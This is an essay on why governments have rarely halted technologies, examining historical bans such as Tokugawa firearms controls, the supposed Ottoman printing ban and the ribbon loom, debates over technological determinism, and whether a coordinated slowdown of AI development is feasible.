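# Why governments have rarely halted technological progress, and whether AI could be an exception

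## What would count as a government halting a technology?

For centuries, governments have tried to stop technologies. Canada banned margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely because the dairy industry lobbied for it, and a 1995 United Nations protocol banned laser weapons designed to blind people. Anders Sandberg reviews more than a dozen such attempts in *Differential Technology Development* and finds that none of the bans was completely effective. Many people conclude from records like this that governments cannot stop a useful technology and will not stop artificial intelligence (AI).

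In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for a coordinated slowdown of AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him in public, according to Digital Journal's *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026).

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach 2026) analyses six US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024 in which senators heard that nobody could halt AI. William Dally of the chipmaker NVIDIA testified that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a subcommittee chair, said of a proposed pause: "I don't think it's going to happen." Leach argues that this belief kept slower development off the agenda, even though Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away. We cannot tell from the transcripts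 whether the belief drove the policy, because a senator who opposes a pause for other reasons may also find it convenient to call one impossible.

### The strong claim and the weak claim

The strong form of the claim is that no useful technology can be stopped. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) defend a version of it in *The future of AI is already written*, arguing that bans and other barriers "only delay the inevitable". The philosopher Nick Bostrom put a related idea more carefully in his "technology completion conjecture", which Sandberg discusses. It holds that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them, so long as scientific and technological effort does not effectively cease. Because the conjecture has no deadline, it is compatible with a ban that lasts two hundred years, and it offers little guidance to a government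 deciding what to do about the next ten years.

The weak claim is that halts seldom happen and seldom last. The best-known evidence for it comes from the writer Kevin Kelly, in *The Futility of Prohibition*, published in The Technium. He looked for every large-scale prohibition of a technology in the past thousand years and found about 40. He counted official bans by a nation, a religious group or a whole culture. Most lasted no longer than the technology's normal working life, and he concluded that prohibitions are "in effect postponements".

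One clear counterexample would disprove the strong claim, but the weak claim could still be true if there were several. A government could accept the weak claim and still think a particular ban was worth attempting.

### Stages of a technology, and some words for AI

A technology passes through stages, and a law may apply to only one of them. Invention is the discovery that something can be done, development makes it work, and deployment puts it to use. The technology then spreads as other people adopt it and adjust their habits and institutions to it. *AI as Normal Technology* applies a similar scheme to AI: the large language model is a method, a code editor built on it is a product, and people who make simple apps with that editor are early adopters.

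*Bring on the Technology Bans* (Toyama, 2019) reports that in July 2019 Oakland, California, barred its city departments from using facial recognition. The ban covered one kind of deployment and did not restrict the companies developing the software. A 1996 US law applied at an earlier stage, denying federal money to research that destroys human embryos, but Sandberg notes that private money kept the field going. Companies care a good deal about which stage a rule targets. Leach quotes IBM's Christina Montgomery asking at the Senate hearings for rules on specific uses of AI but not on "the technology itself".

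*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives standard definitions of the terms used for these stages in AI. General-purpose AI can do many kinds of task, and frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time. An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Training builds the model by repeatedly adjusting those weights against examples. Inference is running the model to get an answer. Both use compute, which includes chips and the software and data centres that support them. Engineers usually measure the compute used in a training run in floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download.

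Training is part of developing AI, while most inference is part of deploying it, so a government could restrict one without the other. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a regime in which governments would limit training by the amount of compute it uses, move large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. People could keep using existing models. But if someone created a catastrophically dangerous model, inspectors would have to monitor inference too.

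These terms also help assess Dally's genie argument, which was that AI algorithms are public and that anyone can send AI software anywhere in the world. That is a good reason to doubt that a state could recall an open-weight model. It is a much weaker reason to think that a state could not stop anyone from training a new, larger model, because a large training run needs many chips as well as an algorithm.

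### Halts and delays

From here on, a "halt" means stopping the development or use of a technology for years or more when it would otherwise have gone ahead. A delay is a postponement after which the technology goes ahead. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas sets a stricter standard for what he calls restraint, which requires a decision to withhold indefinitely from developing a technology, or at least from deploying it. But nobody can observe whether a halt will last indefinitely. Most countries ban the cloning of human beings, and so far the bans have held, but Barnett and colleagues point out that cloning has been feasible for only about one human generation. Any halt still in force may turn out to be a delay, so a judgment about it should state the date on which it was made.

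A delay can be worthwhile even if it is only temporary. Suppose a technology will bring a benefit of 100 if it is safe and a loss of 1,000 if it is not, and the chance that it is unsafe is one in ten. Going ahead immediately has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000, or −10. Abandoning it permanently has a value of 0. If waiting a few years means a loss of 5 but reveals whether the technology is safe, then waiting, and going ahead only if it is safe, has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 5, or 85.

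The value of a delay depends on whether people learn anything during it. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) presents a formal model in which people learn about a technology both by developing it further and by letting time pass. Each step forward is risky because it is irreversible, but people are impatient and waiting delays the benefits. Restraint now preserves the option to halt later if the technology turns out to be dangerous. A delay is much less useful when people can learn about the danger only by building the technology.

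### Where the stop applies, and who imposes it

A country can halt a technology completely within its borders without changing what is available in the rest of the world. Kelly objects to bans largely on these grounds, arguing that what one place forbids will thrive in another. A national halt can have more effect when most of the work happens in that country. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) observes that a short pause by the United States alone could have some effect, because most frontier AI development happens there, while a long halt would need global enforcement.

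People outside government can also stop a technology. A company may suppress a workable invention by keeping it off the market, though states can suppress inventions too. A profession may refuse to do the work. *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a list by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, includes geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, where opposition from scientists and environmental groups has held up the experiments needed first. Sometimes customers lose interest. Electric cars had as large a share of the American market as petrol cars in the 1900s, but they declined without a government ban. On Maas's account, this was partly because buyers thought petrol cars more masculine and better for touring.

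### Four tests for a case

A historical episode counts as a government halting a technology if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

- Did the technology work, or would it have worked with a realistic amount of further effort?
- Did someone expect to gain from it?
- Did the government's intervention cause the stop?
- Did the stop last for years, or spread to other countries?

In a hypothetical case, a chemist develops a glue that lets builders put up the frame of a house in a day. Doctors worry about the fumes, and in 1990 one country's parliament bans the sale of the glue.

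Forty trial houses are still standing, so the glue worked. The manufacturer had built a factory and taken orders, so someone expected to gain. It is harder to establish that the ban stopped builders from using the glue, because that depends on what would have happened without it. A neighbouring country had no ban, and its builders bought more glue every year, which suggests that builders in the first country would have done the same. If sales had collapsed in both countries because a cheaper kind of screw came on the market, the ban would not have been the cause. The law is still in force thirty years later, and no other parliament has copied it. The ban therefore counts as a national halt to deployment, but not a global one, and development continued abroad. If parliament had repealed the law in 1993 and builders had then taken up the glue, the ban would count as a delay of three years.

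Each real case tends to fail on one question. A 1977 treaty prohibits the military use of weather modification, but it is doubtful how much the treaty stopped. The cloud seeding that American forces tried in Vietnam was unreliable, and Sandberg notes that a militarily useful version still does not exist. He attributes the success of the cloning bans to very low demand, so they are weak cases on expected gain. England's mechanised sawmills fail on cause because, according to Maas, investors avoided them for centuries in the mistaken belief that Parliament had outlawed them.

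The question about gain resembles the criterion in AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which collects cases where someone might have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held back. The project also requires that they held back because of harm to others or another concern that didn't affect them directly. The four questions above leave out motive because a margarine ban that protects dairy farmers is as much evidence of a state's power to stop a technology as a ban that protects the public. It may be weaker evidence of whether a state would act on a warning of danger.

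### Why the count is uncertain

Nobody has a reliable total of halted technologies, and the errors run in both directions.

Two effects make halts look rarer than they were. The first is survivorship bias, the distortion that comes from looking only at what lasted. Historians can study the weapons that armies built, but designs that were never built leave few records, if any. Maas adds that when a state turns down a promising technology because of its risks, later observers tend to assume that the technology could never have worked and that the state would otherwise have raced to build it.

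The opposite mistake is to credit a ban with ending a technology that would have been abandoned anyway. AI Impacts lists airships as a plausible case of restraint, but aeroplanes would probably have replaced them whatever governments did. The group says it has investigated only three cases on its list: nuclear power, geoengineering, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. It has yet to study another eleven, several of which it marks as applying only "in some countries". Even for the investigated cases, the estimates of forgone value span a factor of ten.

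Kelly's list of 40 prohibitions records bans that were declared, but he concedes that it is much harder to tell whether bans work while they last. The list also lacks a denominator, so forty bans in a thousand years might mean that states usually fail when they try to stop a technology, or that they seldom try. Only the first would be evidence that a determined government would struggle. His finding that bans have become shorter over time rests on a chart of prohibitions that had already ended. Some of the shortening must come from that selection, because a ban that began in 1980 appears on the chart only if it was over by 2020, and so lasted no more than forty years.

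Even the famous cases are disputed. Kelly says Japan's shoguns outlawed the gun for a century, while Maas says 250 years. Sandberg considers both the length and the effect of the Chinese bans on overseas trade and the Ottoman ban on printing highly debatable.

Even with a better count, we would still have to decide which earlier technologies AI resembles. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology, and mentions others that compare AI with aviation or the internet. The choice matters because states have restrained nuclear, chemical and biological weapons with partial success, whereas, by Kelly's account, electricity, computers and the internet spread despite authorities' attempts at wide bans. Critics of the nuclear comparison say that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware, while AI has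 uses across the economy. Hatz accepts this difference but still thinks the comparison is useful, because we can learn from it even when it shows that a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

The choice of comparison can also settle the argument in advance. Barnett and colleagues set nuclear power aside because coal and gas do much the same job, and say the real test is a technology with no substitute. That distinction is fair, but if every technology a state gave up is later judged not to have been valuable enough, no case could ever count against the strong claim. To avoid this, the question about gain has to be answered by what people expected at the time.

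## Is technological progress inevitable?

Technological determinism is the theory that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adjust to it. Strict determinists expect that every attempt to stop a useful technology will fail. Political economists, who study how power and money affect each other, make the narrower prediction that an attempt will fail when the rulers who could block the technology have more to gain from allowing it, or when a rival state adopts it. Governments also face the Collingridge dilemma, which is that they usually learn about a technology's harms only after it has become hard to control.

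### The Mechanize argument

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. In their 2025 essay, Barnett and colleagues reason roughly as follows:

1. Each technology depends on earlier ones, so physical constraints largely fix the order of discovery. Nobody could build a telescope before someone had learned to grind lenses.
2. Once the prerequisites exist, invention follows quickly, and several people often arrive at it independently. By the essay's estimate, the compute for a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.
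3. Societies without contact arrive at similar technologies, which suggests that a problem often has only one efficient solution.
4. When a technology offers a quick, overwhelming advantage and has no good substitute, attempts to prevent it fail.
5. AI that can do any job would offer such an advantage, because a country that refused it would fall far behind.

They conclude that someone will build AI that replaces human workers, and that the only real choice is whether to speed this up or wait for others to build it. The essay ends by advertising jobs at the company, which is a reason to check its premises but not to reject them.

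Hardly anyone disputes that technologies depend on earlier ones. In his 1967 essay *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Robert Heilbroner argued that societies develop technologies in a rough sequence because they are limited by what they know and what they can make. A steam engine, for example, needs metalworkers who can bore an accurate cylinder. He also pointed out that several people often make the same invention at once, and that inventions rarely appear far ahead of their time.

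But such a sequence still leaves many technologies that could be developed next. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the Mechanize essay, Luke Drago accepts that nobody could have built the internet before the industrial revolution, but he denies that tools for attacking computers had to come before tools for defending them. Heilbroner limited his own thesis to an era in which capitalism had unleashed technical change and society had only rudimentary means of guiding it. On that view, determinism describes a society with weak institutions and could stop being true if those institutions improved.

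### How often do people invent the same thing?

*Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) listed 148 inventions that two or more people had made independently at about the same time, and concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place. Robert Merton later collected more than 260 cases. *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963) suggested that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are working on the problem. A government can do little about the accumulated knowledge and tools once the knowledge is public, but it can do a good deal to change how many investigators work on a problem, by paying them to or forbidding them to.

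Merton also held that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, even those that only one person made. *Classics in Historiography of Science* gives the example of Henry Cavendish, who left unpublished many discoveries that other scientists later made themselves. Merton's claim is persuasive for Cavendish's discoveries, but as a general claim it is hard to refute, because one can always say that publishing a lone discovery stopped someone else from making it.

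Like Kelly's list of prohibitions, the lists lack a denominator. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that try to supply one. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said that someone had beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were on average halfway through their projects, the risk of being beaten was about 2.5% per project. In structural biology, where researchers deposit each protein model in a shared database before publication, 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. American patent disputes between rival inventors imply a rate of only about 0.02%.

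Clancy uses these figures to estimate what would happen if a discoverer gave up. If someone else has a 2% chance of publishing the idea each year, the chance that nobody does so in twenty years is 0.98²⁰, or 67%. At 3% a year, it is 54%. On this estimate, nobody else would publish most ideas for at least twenty years.

Important ideas attract more people, however, and if the chance that someone else makes a discovery is 10% a year, the chance of a twenty-year gap falls to 12%. The protein data support this, since the most popular group of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Clancy concludes that central discoveries would be made even without their original discoverers, but that more peripheral ones might not be. He thinks the discoveries at risk are those whose importance nobody sees in advance.

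In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Brian Potter (2025) searched for independent efforts behind about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970. He found multiple efforts of some kind in 105 cases, counting even descriptions of a workable mechanism, and multiple successes or near-successes in 72, or 38%. That share is far above the rates for ordinary papers and patents, but well below the "almost all" that the legal scholar Mark Lemley reports for significant technologies in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*. Potter's count could still be too low, because once one inventor succeeds, the others have less reason to finish.

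It is also uncertain how independent the inventors were. *Progression of the Inevitable* recounts that Darwin and Wallace both reached natural selection after reading the same book by Thomas Malthus. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) tested Merton's theory with citation data from more than 40 million articles. It counted papers as a multiple discovery when they independently displaced the same older work in later citations. Breakthroughs did tend to come in multiples, but the sizes of the groups did not fit the pattern that independent chance would produce. The test is loose, since two papers can replace the same predecessor without having discovered the same thing.

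If discoveries were made purely by chance, many would be made more than once and many others would be missed. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 blindfolded people each reaching for one of 1,000 apples. On average, two or more people would reach for the same apple in about 264 cases, and about 368 apples would be left untouched.

### Societies that developed apart

Kelly (2010) writes that the ideal experiment would be to replay history and see whether the same inventions appeared in the same order. Comparing societies that developed without contact comes closest to this. Barnett and colleagues compare the Aztecs with the Spanish who arrived in 1519, after more than 10,000 years of separation. Both had irrigated farming, cities on rectangular grids, the concept of zero, dyed cotton clothing, money and a bureaucracy that collected taxes.

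Drago replies with the example of the wheel. The peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but built no carts and used no potter's wheel, although the Maya laid paved roads, one of them more than sixty miles long. Some historians explain this by the lack of draught animals. Drago is not convinced, because people can push wheelbarrows, and the Incas had llamas but loaded cargo onto the animals' backs.

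The case shows that a society can have an idea for centuries without putting it to much use, but not that anyone chose to restrain the wheel. No ruler is known to have forbidden it, and carts may not have been worth building in that terrain. Crawford (2022), in *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?*, proposes that an invention's absence needs explaining only if the invention was technically possible and had a market. A determinist who includes economic incentives among the causes can therefore accept the missing carts, but must give up the idea that invention leads quickly to use.

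Scientific communities have also been separated more recently. When the First World War split the scientific world, citations to work from the enemy side fell by 85%. Clancy describes a study of paper titles that found the two sides' research topics moved further apart each year until the war ended. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole fields that Americans had barely entered. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for 20 years before he took it to a Soviet colleague, who knew of work on such problems. These communities started with the same textbooks but diverged within a few years or decades. How far they diverged on the most important results is less clear.

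### What the evidence leaves open

Major technologies seldom depend on any one inventor. If Alexander Graham Bell had quit inventing in 1875, we would still have the telephone, probably from Elisha Gray, whose lawyer filed papers for a nearly identical design on the same day as Bell's. We learn much less from such cases about what happens when a law removes the reward for every inventor at once, because most of the inventors in them were free to work and could expect to profit or win credit.

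The timing of inventions is less fixed than their order. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) describes a later project in which Potter used the AI model Claude to estimate how early people could have made many inventions. Most came soon after they became possible. The aeroplane needed a light, powerful engine, which existed by about 1880, so someone might have flown in the late 1880s, about fifteen years before the Wright brothers did in 1903. A historian might call that a short delay, but most people would not. General anaesthesia, the stethoscope and reinforced concrete came much later than they could have. The estimated dates are rough because they are judgments about events that never happened.

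The Mechanize argument depends most on its claim about overwhelming advantage, which the essay supports with failed attempts at control. Catholic monarchies could not contain the printing press, British machine designs leaked abroad despite an export ban, and American restrictions on strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s. In each case a working version already existed, and someone could carry the knowledge across a border. These cases are weaker evidence about a technology that nobody has yet built and that requires a large, visible investment. Nuclear weapons, which the essay also cites, are a better example for the determinist because they are expensive and hard to make, but only nine states have them.

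Drago points out that the essay's claim narrows from technologies in general, which "emerge almost spontaneously", to those that give a decisive advantage. Under the narrower claim, governments could stop most technologies. Barnett and colleagues accept that bans can cause delay, so they disagree with advocates of slower AI partly about whether delay is desirable.

Drago proposes steering technological progress. Governments subsidised renewable energy for years before it could compete with coal, and now it can. If restraint is easy when a good substitute exists, a state can make restraint easier by paying to develop one. For AI, Drago wants developers to build tools that keep human workers competitive. His company, Workshop Labs, works on such tools, though he admits he cannot guarantee the approach will succeed.

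Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, objects that the determinists treat humanity's present lack of coordination as permanent, when a civilisation that acted more deliberately could choose which technologies to develop. His objection resembles Heilbroner's qualification and is logically sound. But it does not show whether states can learn to coordinate before the technology arrives, and someone sympathetic to Mechanize would challenge it on that point.

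One can accept most of the determinism and still reject the advice. In *Water Above the Ocean*, Keller, who calls himself a technodeterminist, compares AI to the end of the British Empire. Independence was coming to the colonies in any case, but Canada and Australia left slowly and peacefully, while hundreds of thousands died in India. Keller argues only that people who speed the process up are responsible for doing so. He does not want the United States to stop AI on its own, and he takes into account the lives that would be lost through delay.

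### Rivalry between states

The economic historian Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics, gives a political reason why bans fail. His argument begins with resistance to new techniques, which destroy the value of old skills and equipment. The people who have these skills and equipment learn to use politics to protect themselves. Mokyr thinks this helps explain why, as the historian Donald Cardwell noticed, no country has stayed at the forefront of technology for very long.

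Mokyr argues that Europe as a whole kept advancing because it consisted of many competing states. An inventor or thinker who met hostility in one state could move to another. When Louis XIV outlawed Protestantism in France in 1685, Huguenot craftsmen took their skills to England, Prussia and the Dutch Republic. Rulers also knew that a neighbour with better ships, guns or industry might defeat them, so opposing new techniques became dangerous. A single empire covering the same territory could have blocked a technique everywhere within it.

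When there are many independent states, an invention is likely to go ahead somewhere even if almost all of them oppose it. Suppose each ruler has a 90% chance of blocking an invention. Under a single empire, it has a 10% chance of going ahead. With ten states deciding independently, the chance that all of them block it is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so it has a 65% chance of going ahead in at least one. With fifty states, that chance rises to about 99.5%.

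The arithmetic holds only if the rulers decide independently, which they don't if they sign a treaty or all fear the same accident. The inventor also has to be able to do the work in whichever state permits it, which is easier for a watchmaker than for someone who needs a nuclear reactor. Mokyr did not think political division was enough. Europe also had a network of scholars who wrote to one another across borders, so an idea that one state suppressed could survive elsewhere. People who say that China would continue developing AI if the United States stopped are making a two-country version of the rivalry argument.

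### Why a ruler might block an invention

Mokyr's account explains why a ban in one country may achieve little, but not why a ruler would want one, given that a richer country pays more tax. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson offer an explanation in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006). In their model, innovation makes the economy richer but also disrupts it, which can erode the advantages that keep a ruler in office. They call the resulting fear of losing power the political replacement effect. A ruler who would lose only money can allow the innovation and tax the proceeds, but a ruler who loses power can no longer collect the tax.

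In a simplified example, a country produces 100 a year, and its ruler takes a fifth, or 20. A new technology would raise output to 130 and the ruler's income to 26. A ruler who loses office gets nothing. The table shows three rulers with different chances of staying in office.

| Ruler | Chance of keeping office if the ruler blocks | Chance if the ruler allows | Expected income from blocking | Expected income from allowing | Choice |
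|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmly entrenched | 99% | 95% | 19.8 | 24.7 | Allow |
| Established but vulnerable | 90% | 60% | 18.0 | 15.6 | Block |
| Facing strong competition | 50% | 50% | 10.0 | 13.0 | Allow |

The entrenched ruler has little to fear from change, and the ruler with strong competitors has little advantage left to lose, so neither has much reason to block the technology. The ruler in the middle blocks it to avoid an expected personal loss of 2.4, which reduces the country's output by 30 a year.

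The citizens have a reason to buy this ruler off, since their own share would rise from 80 to 104, but they cannot make a binding promise to keep paying after the ruler has fallen. By then the ruler would have no means of making them pay. Acemoglu and Robinson's argument relies on this problem.

A foreign threat changes the calculation. Suppose that a vulnerable ruler who blocks the technology runs a 20% risk of conquest by a neighbour that adopts it. The expected income from blocking falls from 18 to 14.4, which is less than 15.6, so the ruler now allows it. This is how the rivalry Mokyr describes can affect a single ruler's decision. But suppose that office also brings 20 a year in privileges unrelated to the technology. Blocking is then worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 40, or 28.8, and allowing is worth 0.6 × 46, or 27.6, so the ruler blocks the technology again despite the risk of conquest.

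The model therefore predicts that some governments will succeed in blocking even very profitable technologies, and it describes which ones. Acemoglu and Robinson support it with nineteenth-century comparisons, such as that between the British and German elites, who were ready to industrialise, and the Russian and Austrian monarchies, which were reluctant. The comparisons fit the model, but it is hard to measure how secure a ruler felt without looking at what the ruler then did.

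The rulers in the model act only from self-interest, but self-interest could also lead them to restrict a technology for safety reasons if it endangered the government itself.

### The Collingridge dilemma

A government may have both the power and the motive to control a technology and still act at the wrong time. David Collingridge described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to control, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are plain, control is slow and expensive. One of his examples is a British royal commission of the 1900s whose main worry about the motor car was the dust it raised from untarred roads.

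Late control is difficult because other things have adapted to the technology by then. Once people have bought houses that they can reach only by car, restricting cars affects where they live and work. Collingridge still thought control was possible, and he advised governments to prefer technologies and policies that they could easily reverse, so that a mistake would do less harm once it was discovered.

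The dilemma is a tendency with exceptions on both sides. Governments can sometimes foresee harm, most obviously with weapons, where harm is the purpose. They banned blinding lasers without waiting for soldiers to be blinded. Late control can also succeed. Oil companies began selling leaded petrol in the 1920s, and car engines and refineries came to depend on it. Country after country still banned it, and the last sales for ordinary cars ended in 2021, after lead had poisoned people for almost a century.

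### Forecasts about AI

A government that wants to act early has to rely on forecasts, and forecasters disagree about AI at a basic level. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) examines the dispute over whether artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across many tasks) will transform society. It divides the participants into "transformationalists" and "skeptics". Strong transformationalists think the change is inevitable, and weak ones think it is likely. Weak skeptics accept long-range forecasting but disagree about the rate of progress, while strong skeptics doubt that such forecasts are meaningful.

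Fisher and Severini find that the disagreement is largely philosophical. It depends on whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether technological growth will continue to accelerate. They argue that science cannot prove an answer to any of these questions. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, fits history to an exponential curve, while the forecaster Theodore Modis fits much of the same data to S-curves that flatten out. Both methods have produced poor forecasts. The historian Henry Adams calculated in 1909 that progress would approach "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption in 2005 and expected adoption to level off at about 72%, but in the United States it has passed 90%.

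This finding is an interpretation of what the participants wrote, and it probably goes too far if it suggests that evidence cannot help. Governments need to know whether a machine can do a chemist's work or break into a bank, which people can test, rather than whether it is truly intelligent. The finding is a stronger objection to claims about the distant future, including the claim that full automation will come whatever anyone decides.

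Fisher and Severini also warn that believing a technology is inevitable can help bring it about. A company that thinks transformative AI is certain to arrive has a reason to build it first, which gives its rivals a reason to hurry. Some of the speed that determinists attribute to technology would then come from the belief that it is inevitable.

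## Did rulers and guilds before 1900 manage to stop new machines?

Mokyr argued that rivalry between states defeats bans. If he is right, a ruler with no rivals nearby should have the best chance of enforcing one. Japan came close to that condition under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed from 1603 to 1867. For more than two centuries it fought no major foreign war and allowed Europeans only limited contact.

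### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

On the traditional account, Portuguese travellers brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543. By the 1590s, gunners made up about 30% of the Japanese forces invading Korea. Noel Perrin, an English professor at Dartmouth College, argued in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) that after 1637 the Japanese stopped using guns for over 200 years and went back to the sword. The book appealed to readers who hoped for nuclear disarmament, and English-language writers still cite it on both sides of the American gun debate.

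Japanese historians have rejected Perrin's account since the 1980s (Enomoto 2018, *Giving Up the Gun?*). The warlord Hideyoshi did order peasants to hand over their weapons in 1588, and the first article of his decree listed firearms. But the second article mentioned only swords, and in practice most of his officials did the same, because they mainly wanted to distinguish warriors from everyone else. Peasants kept guns to protect crops and to hunt. In 1687, peasants in the Matsumoto domain owned more than 1,000 guns, while the domain's warriors had 200. In 1745, the 955 households of one mountain district had 436 guns, and by 1836 they had 586. Even after the Amakusa uprising of 1637–38, in which peasants shot at government troops, a new lord returned the 324 guns his predecessor had confiscated.

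Japan's shogunate did restrict gunmaking. *Tools and regalia* (Galindo García, 2026) describes how, from 1607, the shogunate required gunsmiths in Nagahama, one of the main centres, to get approval from the capital for what they made and sold. It later paid them a stipend whether or not they produced anything, so that they would not need to look for unauthorised customers. In Sakai, another centre, output peaked at 3,883 guns in 1653, almost half a century after the first controls, partly because farmers could get licences. By around 1700 it had fallen to about 500 a year or fewer. New designs hardly spread. Japanese officials knew of the flintlock by 1643, and a Dutch captain gave one to the shogun in 1721, but the country's gunsmiths went on making matchlocks.

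It is hard to say how much of this decline came from the rules and how much from peace. Alexander Astroth, quoted by the blogger lupusyonderboy in *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* (2021), argues that the shogunate ended gun-making deliberately and that peace had not made guns irrelevant. *Gun Manufacturing Around Japan*, by Japan's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism, gives some support for his view. It reports that the lord of Sendai secretly sent craftsmen to learn the trade and set up a hidden gun works. He would hardly have done this unless people wanted more guns and the shogun was limiting them, though it also shows that the limits could be evaded.

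Foreign pressure ended the restrictions. After Britain defeated China in the Opium War of 1839–42, Japanese gunnery teachers took up Western drill, and in 1853 an American squadron arrived to demand trade. In 1855 the shogunate planned to make 10,000 modern muskets, according to lecture notes by the University of Tokyo historian Toru Hoya. By then Japan was far behind. At a contest in the Satsuma domain in 1865, an eleven-year-old boy with an American breech-loading rifle hit a metal target at 200 yards every time, while a matchlock expert and his best pupils mostly missed it and barely marked it when they hit.

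Perrin's claim that Japan gave up the gun is therefore wrong, and so are Kelly's and Maas's figures for how long a ban lasted. The shogunate halted the military development of firearms for roughly two hundred years, but peace also contributed, and nobody can separate the two causes. Isolation was nearly necessary for the halt. No neighbour attacked with better weapons while the policy lasted, and the shogunate dropped it within about a decade once foreign warships were able to mount such an attack.

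### Printing in the Ottoman Empire

Istanbul's first press for books in Arabic script opened in 1727, more than 250 years after Gutenberg. The usual explanation is that Sultan Bayezid II banned such printing in 1485 on pain of death and that Selim I renewed the ban in 1515, with the support of religious scholars and of scribes who feared for their livelihoods.

Historians now doubt almost every part of the story that Ottoman sultans banned printing. Ayalon reports in *The Arabic Print Revolution* that nobody has found a copy of either edict. The story seems to go back to André Thevet, a sixteenth-century French traveller who repeated rumours. *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (Schwartz, 2017) traces the rumour from early modern Europe to nineteenth-century Ottoman writers, who adopted it, and then to twentieth-century historians. The evidence about the scribes is also weak, because it rests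 largely on a visitor's figure of 80,000 copyists in Istanbul, which Ayalon calculates would have been about one in three of the city's breadwinners.

The sultans did not keep printing presses out of the Ottoman Empire. Jewish exiles from Spain were printing Hebrew books in Istanbul by the mid-1490s. An Armenian press followed in 1567 and a Greek one in 1627.

Istanbul's printers produced few books even after the sultan permitted printing, which is the strongest reason to doubt that a ban had held printing back. Ibrahim Müteferrika opened his press with an imperial licence and published sixteen books before his death in the 1740s. Between 1727 and 1800, the city's printers produced 24 books in Turkish and Arabic script, with a total of about 13,000 copies. European printers had produced some 30,000 titles by 1500. If an edict had been suppressing a large demand, the number of books should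 have jumped once the state licensed printing. Ayalon suggests that readers already had what they needed from manuscripts and from teachers who recited texts aloud.

The text of one restriction survives. When the empire's chief religious authority approved Müteferrika's press, his ruling excluded books on Islamic law, theology, commentary on the Qur'an and the sayings of the Prophet. That kept printers out of much of the book market, so the low output after 1727 is an imperfect test. But the same ruling put religious scholars in charge of checking the texts, and *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition* (Başaran, 2023) shows that scholars and calligraphers later helped run the presses. The first director of the Imperial Press, which the state founded in 1797, was a professor from a religious college.

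The long absence of printing in Arabic script in the Ottoman Empire does not count as a government halting or delaying a technology, unless someone finds the edicts said to have banned it. The restriction on religious books was real but partial. Isolation cannot explain the absence, since the empire traded with Europe and fought European armies, and Arabic books printed in Europe reached Ottoman libraries. Military rivalry may have put little pressure on the sultans to adopt printing because a press, unlike a better gun, does not directly win battles. The state invested in printing in 1797 because its new school of military engineering urgently needed textbooks.

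### The ribbon loom

An ordinary loom wove one ribbon at a time. The ribbon loom, or engine loom, had a separate shuttle for each ribbon, so one worker could weave several at once. Urban ribbon weavers, whose guilds controlled who could practise the trade, saw that the loom would put many of them out of work.

The Luxury Store (2022), a blog on the history of fashion, retells the best-known story of authorities suppressing a new machine. An Italian abbot named Lancellotti wrote that someone in Danzig had invented a loom around 1530, and that the authorities destroyed it and had the inventor secretly strangled or drowned. His account is poor evidence for the killing, because he got the story second-hand and published it in Venice about a century later. If the authorities did kill the inventor, they delayed the loom by several decades at most, because weavers were using such looms in Leiden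 by 1604 and in London by 1610.

The later bans are better documented. Karl Marx lists them in *Capital* (1867). Dutch decrees restricted the loom in the 1630s, and another in 1661 allowed it under conditions. Cologne banned it in 1676, and the Holy Roman Emperor banned it throughout Germany in 1685. Hamburg's senate had a loom burned in public. A later emperor renewed the ban in 1719, which suggests that weavers had been ignoring it. Saxony openly permitted the loom in 1765.

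Basel, which lay outside the emperor's jurisdiction, took the opposite course. Refugees from France and the Netherlands had started a silk-ribbon industry there. The Historisches Museum Basel dates the industry's success against French competitors to around 1670, when the city's weavers built a multi-ribbon loom of Dutch design. Families in the surrounding countryside worked the looms at home.

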